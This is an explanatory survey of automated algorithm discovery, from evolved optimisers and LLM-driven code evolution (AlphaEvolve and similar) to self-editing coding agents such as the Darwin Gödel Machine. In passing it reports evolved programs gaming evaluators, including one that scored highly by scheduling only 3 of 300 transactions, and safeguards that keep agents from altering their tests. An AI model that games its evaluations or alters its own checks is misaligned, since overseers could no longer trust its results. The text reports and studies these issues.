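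The evidence on language models was mixed. Lion trained a model with 731 million weights up to twice as fast on a small academic collection of text. On a much larger collection, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in how well models trained with Lion and with Adafactor, another standard optimiser, predicted text. With Lion, the largest model's average on 21 language-understanding tests rose only from 61.3 to 61.7. All these measurements come from Lion's developers. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for large language models, praises Lion as compact and readable, but warns that optimisers discovered on small tasks need especially careful checks across model sizes.

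### Why small tests can mislead

Searches like these have to use small tests. The search that found Lion scored each program on a *proxy task*, a smaller version of the real task that took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The real tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. Testing 25,000 programs at that size would take about 3.5 million chip-days.

One problem is that designs learn at different speeds, so a search that stops training early can pick a poor one. When Li and Talwalkar retrained four architectures that DARTS had found, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest after 600. The one with the lowest error after 600 had been third at 100.

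An evolved program can also work by coincidence. In *AutoML-Zero*, some programs used the length of a vector as the size of their learning steps. That length happened to be about right for the compressed images. On larger inputs the length changed, and accuracy could fall dramatically until a researcher replaced that line of the program with an adjustable constant.

The best rule for a small task may be wrong for a large one. When Real and colleagues gave programs very little training time, step sizes that shrink during training evolved in all 30 searches. With ten times as much training, they evolved in only 3 of 30. When training examples were scarce, evolution added noise inside the network, which it never did when examples were plentiful. Both changes make sense under the test conditions, but a large model may have plenty of both training time and examples.

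Longer searches make this worse, because they have more time to find programs that exploit peculiarities of the proxy. Chen and colleagues checked programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one run, performance on the larger task began to fall when the search was 15% complete, even though the proxy score kept rising. They therefore tested programs in stages. Programs that did well on the proxy went on to a task 10 times larger, and only those that beat the standard optimiser there went on to one 100 times larger than the proxy. This limits the computation used for careful testing, but it misses any program that does badly on small tasks and would have done well on large ones.

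Some things do transfer. AmoebaNet-A's cells evolved on tiny images and worked on ImageNet. Oh and others, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned a rule entirely in toy environments that then performed reasonably on Atari games. Variety in the tests may help as much as size. In one set of *AutoML-Zero* experiments, adding handwritten digits to half of the search raised the number of successes on CIFAR-10 from about 4 in 30 to 8 in 30, while searching on digits alone produced none. (With so few runs, the improvement from 4 to 8 could be chance.)

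### An outer loop that uses gradients

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning uses gradients in its outer loop to find good starting weights. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) used the same idea, known as *meta-gradients*, to find a rule for reinforcement learning. A population of agents learns in many environments using a shared rule, which has its own adjustable numbers. The program then works backwards through the agents' weight updates to calculate how each of those numbers affected what the agents learned.

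An example with one weight shows the difference from mutation. If the weight is 3 and the error is the weight squared, the gradient is 6. With a step size of 0.1, one update moves the weight to 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. For any step size s, the error after the update is (3 − 6s)², and its slope at s = 0.1 is −28.8. The outer loop can therefore compute from a single run that a larger step would have lowered the error further, and roughly by how much. Evolution would have to try another step size and compare the errors. As with a network's weights, the advantage over mutation grows with the number of values to adjust.

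*Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the work, reports that the discovered rule, Disco57, scored higher on Atari games than earlier hand-designed rules. The rule was developed on Atari, so its success on three other benchmarks, ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, is better evidence that it generalizes. A second version, Disco103, was developed in a more varied set of environments and performed even better.

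Meta-gradients need a rule that can change smoothly. Replacing a sine with a logarithm is a discrete change, so the searches over programs used mutation. DARTS avoids this problem for architectures by blending the possible operations and learning the proportions. None of these results directly compares evolution with meta-gradients. As late as 2025, Goldie, Wang and colleagues described a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

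### How much of the answer did people supply?

A sceptic could say that people built most of the answer into the search space and that evolution only found the remaining details. One way to check is to compare evolution with random search in the same space, or a similar one. If random search does nearly as well, the design of the space explains most of the success.

| Search | What people supplied | What evolution found | How random search did |
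|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-A | The stack of cells, eight operations, the training method | The wiring inside two kinds of cell | Somewhat worse at first; an improved version came close to leading methods in a similar space |
| AutoML-Zero | The three-part program, the training loop, basic mathematics | The code for predicting and learning | Found nothing on nonlinear data |
| Lion | The gradient, AdamW as a starting point, 45 functions | The sign update and its averaging | The best of two million programs was well below AdamW |

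The objection is largely right about AmoebaNet-A but wrong about *AutoML-Zero*, or at least about its main experiment. The design of the search space still ruled out some methods, such as those that work on batches of examples, because programs processed one example at a time.

Lion is in between. Evolution did much better on the proxy task than a search that could only adjust AdamW's constants, even though that search had four times the computation, so the new instructions mattered. But people had supplied the gradient and the idea of averaging it, and hand-designed optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient already existed. Lion is new mainly in using one averaging rate for the update and another for the memory.

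Across the three cases, when people supplied less, evolution had to discover more and the result was less useful. *AutoML-Zero* searched trillions of programs to beat a small network, while Lion needed tens of thousands of tests to compete with the standard optimiser. The pattern was similar in reinforcement learning. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* notes that attempts to discover algorithms with minimal built-in structure had not succeeded, and instead searches within a mathematical family that already includes a popular hand-designed method. The researchers then studied the learned rule and wrote a simple formula based on it, much as Lion's developers did.

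Relying on human designs doesn't make these searches worthless, since human researchers also start from earlier designs, but it weakens the case for expecting random mutation to replace those researchers. Weight sharing and gradients have since greatly reduced the compute needed for architecture search, and meta-gradients can tune learning rules much too large to evolve one instruction at a time. For programs, the main change has been to let a language model write the variants, which brings human knowledge into the mutations as well as the search space.

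## What changes when a language model writes the variants?

Most random edits to ordinary code break it. Changing one character of a Python program will most likely misspell a name or leave a bracket unmatched, and the program stops with an error. *AutoML-Zero* could rely on random edits because its programs were lists of instructions from a fixed set, so a mutated program would normally still run, even if it learned nothing.

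Another difficulty with real software is that many useful changes need several edits at once. Suppose a training program would do better with AdamW, an optimiser that pulls the weights slightly towards zero. One edit has to switch the optimiser, and another has to add a setting for the strength of the pull. With only the first edit, the program crashes because the setting doesn't exist. With only the second, nothing uses the setting, so the program does no better and selection doesn't favour it. If random mutation makes each edit once in 10,000 attempts, it makes both together about once in 100 million. A language model will often write both in one reply, because they appear together in the code it learned from.

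This is *language-model mutation*, in which a language model writes each new variant. If a fraction p of the variants improve on their parents, the search needs about 1/p variants per improvement, so

cost of one improvement = (cost of writing a variant + cost of testing it) / p

Random edits cost almost nothing to write, but p, the chance that an edit helps, is tiny. If a test costs 1 cent and one edit in 100,000 helps, an improvement costs $1,000 on average. Having a language model write a variant might cost 5 cents, plus 1 cent for the test, but if one variant in 100 helps, an improvement costs $6. However, the search is narrower, since the model tends to produce the kind of code that people already write.

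### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) established the method. It evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, which studies how large or small a collection can be under given rules. FunSearch used a small language model, showed it only earlier solutions, and needed millions of samples. Each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

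Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor, which can rewrite files of several hundred lines in any programming language. It typically needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and an evaluation can run for hours on many chips. The loop works like this:

1. A person writes a program that runs, however badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also writes the evaluator, which returns one or more scores.
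2. AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from its archive, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The prompt can also contain instructions, equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with a list of edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent and gives the text that should replace it. A fast model supplies most of the volume, and a stronger, slower one contributes occasional better ideas.
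4. The evaluator tests the new program in stages of increasing difficulty and drops it if it does badly at any of them.
5. The program goes into the archive with its scores.

The archive combines a quality-diversity method with *islands*, groups of programs that evolve mostly separately, so that one early leader cannot take over everywhere.

AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the answer instead of evolving the answer itself. On many mathematical problems, each candidate program received the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

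### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The usual way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. A search program that AlphaEvolve developed found a method with 48, which works for complex numbers and therefore also for real ones. An earlier Google DeepMind system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 0 and 1 are the sole numbers.

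Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 matters more for large matrices, because the method also works on blocks. Earlier methods that used fewer than 49 don't. A matrix with 4,096 rows is a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, each block is a 4×4 arrangement of smaller ones, and so on for six levels. Since (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications for a matrix of that size. This count ignores additions and the time to move data, so it doesn't show that the method is faster on real chips.

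AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, up from the previous record of 592. Google DeepMind published the constructions, so mathematicians can check them.

The results on Google's own systems are harder to check.

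| What AlphaEvolve changed | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| How a matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini divides its work | A rule that experts had designed | 23% faster on average |
| Gemini's training as a whole, through that kernel | Training with the earlier rule | 1% less time |
| An attention kernel for running a transformer on graphics chips | Code that a compiler had already optimised | 32% faster |
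| How data centres assign jobs to machines | The rule in use at the time | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |

A *kernel* is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. The first two rows are consistent if the kernel they refer to took up about 5% of Gemini's training time. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives a figure of "up to" 32.5% for the attention kernel, in one configuration of one model.

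The scheduling rule gives each machine a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that a job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3, while one where it would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory scores about −10.1. Choosing the second machine would leave a lot of memory that other jobs could not use, because almost no processor capacity would remain.

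Novikov and colleagues tested these changes with some care. They kept half of the matrix shapes for testing when evolving the Gemini kernel, and confirmed the scheduler's simulated gain with measurements across Google's machines. They also reported a less impressive case, in which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but the standard design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

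Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It found better rules for managing a cache in two days, whereas a similar human effort had taken months, and it cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%. In July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that all of Google's cloud customers could use the system, though they have to supply their own evaluator.

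Only Google has measured the effects on its chips, data centres and training runs. The customer results also come from Google's update, which gives few details about the baselines. The gains are plausible, particularly where Google has kept a change in service for over a year, but no outside group has reproduced them.

### Evolving algorithms for learning games

AlphaEvolve can also rewrite learning algorithms. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two methods for finding strategies in games such as poker, where players have hidden information.

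The first method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), improves a strategy over many rounds. In each round it calculates the *regret* for every action, which is how much better or worse that action would have done than the current strategy. It adds up these regrets, and in the next round it chooses actions with large positive totals more often. Its final strategy is the average of those from all the rounds. Variants were scored on *exploitability*, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply to the others. Lower scores were better, and exploitability is zero at an equilibrium.

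AlphaEvolve was allowed to change how the method accumulates regret, turns regret into a strategy and averages the strategies. The search used four small games. Its winning algorithm, VAD-CFR, was then compared with seven human-designed versions on those four games and 14 others. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18.

Li and colleagues next removed the algorithm's components one at a time. Removing the component that tracked how much the regrets were fluctuating typically raised exploitability about sevenfold on the four training games but only about 7% on the new games, so that component had mostly adapted to the games used in the search. Another component left the first 500 rounds out of the average to keep poor early strategies from affecting the answer. Removing it raised exploitability on the new games about a hundredfold.

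The researchers kept only three components. On the new games, the simpler algorithm typically had about 24% lower exploitability than VAD-CFR, but on the training games its exploitability was about six times higher. The second method, which builds a population of strategies and trains new ones against a mixture of them, followed the same pattern. AlphaEvolve had added a blend of two ways of choosing the mixture and a schedule for changing the blend. Removing either one slightly improved the results on new games, and a much simpler version did better still.

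These algorithms come from a single search run. Another run might have found other components, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs. The component that skips 500 rounds may also be suited specifically to their tests, which each lasted 1,000 rounds. As with Lion, people simplified what the search found, and Li and colleagues recommend using the search to propose mechanisms that researchers then test and prune.

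### When writing a candidate costs more than testing it

Language-model mutation adds a second term to the earlier rule of thumb for the cost of a search:

total cost = number of candidates × (model tokens + evaluation)

Companies charge for language models by the *token*, which is a word fragment. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in the logs of 600 runs of three search methods on five tasks. An evolved candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt has to include the parent and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. With *independent sampling*, where the model is given only the task and asked for a fresh program, a candidate took between 4,000 and 6,000.

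Suppose that tokens cost $2 per million and that one test takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, costing 0.2 cents.

| | Evolved candidate | Independent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of tokens | 4.8 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Cost of test | 0.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Total | 5 cents | 1 cent |
| Candidates for $50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Nearly all the cost of evolutionary search comes from running the language model. A study that compares 1,000 evolved candidates with 1,000 independent samples gives evolution five times the budget.

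Now suppose that testing a candidate means training a network for 100 chip-hours, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible for AlphaEvolve. At $2 an hour, each test costs $200, and the tokens add very little. A thousand evolved candidates cost $200,048, which would also buy 1,000 independent samples, so comparing equal numbers of candidates is fair. It also makes sense to spend far more tokens on each proposal if that improves the guesses at all. However, Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises customers to keep their background material under 200,000 tokens, because longer prompts lead to worse variants.

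### How much does the evolutionary loop contribute?

Language models clearly write better variants than random edits do. Researchers disagree about how much the archive, the selection and the islands add.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. Averaged over three runs, results were clearly worse on both problems, matrix multiplication and touching spheres. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reported a similar result for programs that share out the capacity of a mobile network. With 64 proposals per run, every evolutionary version kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. But that comparison matched the methods by number of proposals, which favours evolution when testing takes few resources.

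Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same number of tokens for each approach. They also reran the winning programs to check them, since one had scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 database transactions. After these corrections, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of task and method, and was slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. That problem asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

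The comparison stopped when the budget for independent sampling ran out. By then sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still making progress, so evolution's advantage would probably grow with more tokens. This fits the idea that sampling makes good use of tokens early on and evolution becomes worthwhile once new samples stop helping.

Candidates in the five tasks also took fairly little compute to test. Many improvements to AI systems require a large training run for each candidate, and equal tokens would not be the right basis for comparing searches for them.

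The same problem arises with claims of *sample efficiency*, meaning good results from few candidates. The company Sakana AI built ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, to be sample-efficient. It filters out candidates that resemble earlier ones and learns which language models to call more often. In one run, it packed 26 circles of different sizes into a square with a record total radius, in 150 generations and for about $12.

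*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that part of this efficiency came from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. The system reached its earlier result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem.

They then compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, allowing each method $20 per problem. The first was independent sampling. The second, *sequential conditioned sampling*, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, then asks for another batch and repeats. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential method on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem,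 so differences on individual problems may be due to chance.

The sequential method helps separate two parts of evolution: building on earlier programs and choosing the best ones to build on. On a version of the Heilbronn problem, it matched AlphaEvolve's result with a score of 0.0365, compared with 0.0356 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.0334 for independent sampling. Together with Oved and colleagues' findings, this suggests that building on earlier programs helps on that problem, but careful selection may add little.

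The best of the $20 searches arranged 438 spheres on the problem of touching spheres, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell from this gap how much its evolutionary loop contributed.

Improving the description of a problem can help more than improving the search. For one inequality, all the systems lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered more functions and was easier to optimise, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, a gain roughly twenty times as large as the first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly describes experts using AlphaEvolve who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

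Comparing elaborate systems with each other doesn't show whether they need to be elaborate. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating two other open-source systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets, but this doesn't show how a simple method would have done. The ranking of elaborate systems is also unstable. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

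The choice of language model also affects how well evolution works. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, making about 72,000 calls at a cost of roughly $500. Models that were equally good at solving a task directly often had very different results after 30 generations. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space. Weaker models kept producing novel candidates without refining them, and novelty did not predict a better final result.

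This may be consistent with the success of Novelty Search, which was meant for deceptive problems, because these eight tasks may not be deceptive. Novelty also helped in Zhang and colleagues' runs when the search was already concentrated in a good region.

Part of the researchers' evidence is nearly circular. How often a run beat its own record explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's initial ability did, but a run can finish with a high score only by beating its record. In a more convincing experiment, they replaced some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a poor refiner that had similar initial ability. As they replaced more proposals, performance fell steadily on two of three tasks, while the effect on the third was weaker and less consistent. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer ones may behave differently.

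If the model's judgement matters this much, it could also run the search. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rule for choosing parents with a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and use tools. The agent searches a database of earlier ideas and candidates, decides which to pursue, and runs its own experiments before submitting a program. When it gets stuck, or when rereading its record of the session takes a lot of compute, it writes down what it learned and stops. A new session then starts from the same database without the old reasoning. A separate server scores the submissions, so the agent can't alter the evaluator.

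AgentDiscover matched or beat every baseline that used the same model on eleven mathematical and systems tasks. Its programs would also have come first in seven past programming contests. Its developers ran these tests themselves, and the system also adds fresh sessions and better record-keeping, so the results don't isolate the effect of the freedom to choose parents. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite separate evidence against fixed rules. Gupta and others compared 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets and found that none was reliably better than a simple baseline.

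AgentDiscover still has variation, an archive and an evaluator, but the agent decides how to use the archive. A stronger language model can therefore improve how the system searches as well as the candidates, whereas with a fixed search rule it can improve only the candidates.

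## Can an agent evolve the code that improves it?

AlphaEvolve and similar systems rewrite programs that do other jobs, such as scheduling or multiplying matrices. But the rewriting system is also software. A coding agent, like the one that runs the search in AgentDiscover, could edit its own tools and instructions, and the edited version could then make the next edit. If the edits make the agent better at programming, later edits might be better than earlier ones.

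### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. The machine runs two programs. One works on the task, and the other searches for proofs about the machine itself. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements taken as given about the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards, the resources that computing uses and whatever the designers know about the environment. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

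This test is strict because a machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find something better. Suppose one rewrite would add 5 points of future reward but rule out a second, adding 20, that the machine would make if it waited. Waiting is then the better choice, so the machine can't prove that it should make the first rewrite, assuming its axioms are true. Schmidhuber could therefore show that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms and resources.

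The proofs are hard to find. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber answered that humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, at least for software, since engineers routinely improve programs by trying a change and seeing whether it works.

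Even where a proof exists, it may be impractical to find. Suppose a rewrite gives a coding agent a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how a language model with billions of weights uses it on tasks the agent has not yet seen. Proving that it helps would require axioms that precisely describe both the model and the tasks, and nobody knows how to write them.

### Testing instead of proving

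Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts with one simple coding agent. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. DGM then repeats this loop:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. High scorers have a better chance, and so do agents with few children.
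2. Diagnose a failure. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. Edit the code. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the best agents get another 140.
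5. Store the child in the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) ÷ (1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 60% and has four working children has a weight of 0.73 ÷ 5, or about 0.15. One that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5, so DGM picks it more than three times as often. A childless agent that scores only 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so DGM still picks it occasionally.

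Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations on each benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix real problems that users reported in Python projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark score is the better guide, because a search partly selects agents that happen to suit its own tests. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, with an average of 40.7% on the search tasks and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

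The edits were the kind a human programmer might make. DGM changed the file tool so that the agent could view selected lines and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. It also had the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best attempt. Two ancestors of the final agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded their lineage.

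None of these edits changed the language model. In the SWE-bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered both the first agent and the last, and only the prompts, tools and control code around it changed. DGM also could not edit the o1 diagnosis, the rule for choosing parents or the tests. An agent that can write Python could in principle rewrite the script that trains its language model, but Zhang and colleagues left that out because training is expensive.

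### How far to trust the scores

SWE-bench Verified has since been discredited as a measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released this version of the benchmark, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

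The faults don't explain the whole rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But a better agent may also be better at drawing out solutions the model had memorised, so 50% may overstate its skill on new problems. The o1 model also had access to the benchmark's private tests when it diagnosed a failure, which might have led it to build in the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the edits by hand and found no sign that it had.

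Results on other tasks and models are therefore more informative than the headline score. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the starting agent solved 23% and the evolved one 33%.

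The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. When the researchers changed its language model and tested it on Polyglot again, it beat the starting agent by 1.3 points with one model and 1.2 with another. Gains that small could easily be chance. The researchers also count these results as evidence of generalisation, but most of that evidence comes from the SWE-bench run.

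### How much did self-modification add?

The researchers removed parts of DGM to see which ones mattered. One version keeps the archive but has the original agent make every edit, so the editor never improves. A second version always edits the best agent found so far. A third has no archive and always edits the latest working agent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
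| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

Without an archive, the search hardly improved, because one bad edit left every later agent worse off. The version with a fixed editor is the important comparison for recursive improvement. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with DGM's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with DGM's 24. So more than half of DGM's gain on each benchmark would have happened even if the agents had never got better at editing agents.

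The remaining 11 points could come from better editors. This would fit another measurement from the SWE-bench runs, in which 51.3% of DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the editor was fixed. That is fairly direct evidence that the later agents edited their own code more reliably.

But Sunehag's criterion requires the improved system to do more with the same work, or as much with less. The comparison gave each version the same number of iterations, but a full DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed editor cost about $10,000. Some of the evolved agents use more computation per task, for instance by making several attempts. With another $12,000, the version with the fixed editor might have closed part of the gap, although its gains had tapered off early. DGM probably did get somewhat better at improving itself, but we can't tell from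 this experiment whether it did so for the same amount of work.

Most of the money went on evaluation. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code and so took the full test, which brought the total to roughly $14,000 before the extra tests for the leading agents. The whole run took two weeks. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks, with a cheaper model, cost about $5.

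### Judging an agent by its descendants

DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a good programmer will also make good changes to itself. This assumption can be wrong. An agent might solve more tasks with a complicated workflow that makes its code hard to edit, while a simpler agent with a good editing tool scores lower but produces better children.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge an agent by its *clade*, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. (Julian Huxley was the biologist from whom they took the idea.) Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), adds up all the tests that the members of a clade have passed and divides by all the tests they have taken. Here is a small example with two possible parents:

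| Agent | Own tests passed | Tests passed by its three children | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3, 2 and 4 of 10 | 15 of 40, or 37.5% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6, 5 and 7 of 10 | 22 of 40, or 55% |

Between these two, DGM would choose A about 2.7 times as often as B. Both have three children, so only their own scores matter. HGM favours B, whose children have all improved on it. The clade score is also based on 40 tests instead of 10, so luck affects it less.

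For each agent, HGM draws a random pass rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible, and it edits the agent with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, occasionally selects from a clade with few tests even if its score isn't the highest, because its plausible range is wide. After every step, HGM also chooses whether to create a new agent or give an existing one another test. DGM tests each child in fixed batches as soon as it is created, whereas HGM can drop a child that keeps failing and go back to an older agent.

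On both benchmarks, the clade score was a better guide to an agent's long-term potential than the scores used by DGM and SICA, another self-editing agent. Its correlation with that potential was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, while the other scores had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as having the best agent so far make the next edit.) HGM's best agent scored 56.7% in the SWE-bench search, compared with 53.3% for DGM, which used 2.38 times as many processor-hours. The saving in money may be different, since such agents also run up large bills for language-model calls.

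Wang and colleagues also have a theorem that connects their method to the original Gödel machine. Their method tries to estimate the expected score of the best agent that a clade will eventually contain. A search that knew the true value for every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that every self-edit uses the same amount of resources and that proofs use none. HGM has only an estimate based on past tests, and a new agent has no descendants to test, so the theorem explains why HGM estimates this value but doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be accurate.

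A high clade score isn't evidence of recursive improvement either. Suppose agent C and each of its three children pass 7 of 10 tests. C's clade scores 70%, well above B's, though none of the children improved on C. Sunehag's criterion compares each system with the one that produced it, and by that measure B is the better improver. Wang and colleagues built the clade score to find a good final agent, and it is useful for that. Their evolved agent did well with a different model and on another set of tasks from the same benchmark, where it matched the best human-designed agents whose results had been officially checked.

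### Making the improver editable

HGM changes how the search picks parents, but people still wrote the new rule. In DGM, people also wrote the procedure that decides what to improve. Both systems rely on the overlap between coding and self-editing. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not automatically become better at changing its own code.

Jenny Zhang, who co-led the work on DGM, tried to remove this dependence in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *Hyperagents* combines a *task agent*, which does the task, and a *meta agent*, which makes the edits, in one program. The meta agent can edit any part of that program, including itself. The language model, the rule for choosing parents and the tests remain fixed, as in DGM.

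On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is comparable to DGM. It also improved at tasks other than coding. Its score at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0% to 71%, while a human-designed reviewing agent scored 63%. The 0% is misleading because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A version of DGM that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, but the difference between it and the new system was not statistically significant.

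The researchers then tested the ability to improve separately from the ability to do the task. They moved programs that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting task agent. They also transferred each half of the program on its own.

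| Transferred from the earlier tasks | Gain in grading accuracy, median of five runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both halves | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

This is close to the experiment that *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends. The original and evolved meta agents started with the same task agent, had the same number of attempts and worked on a task that neither had seen. The evolved one made much larger improvements, and earlier versions of the program had made the edits that produced it. This appears to meet Sunehag's criterion for a single step of recursive improvement.

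The evolved meta agents had learned to keep a table of scores across generations and to store notes for later edits. One note recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. Neither practice is specific to reviewing papers, which helps explain why they transferred.

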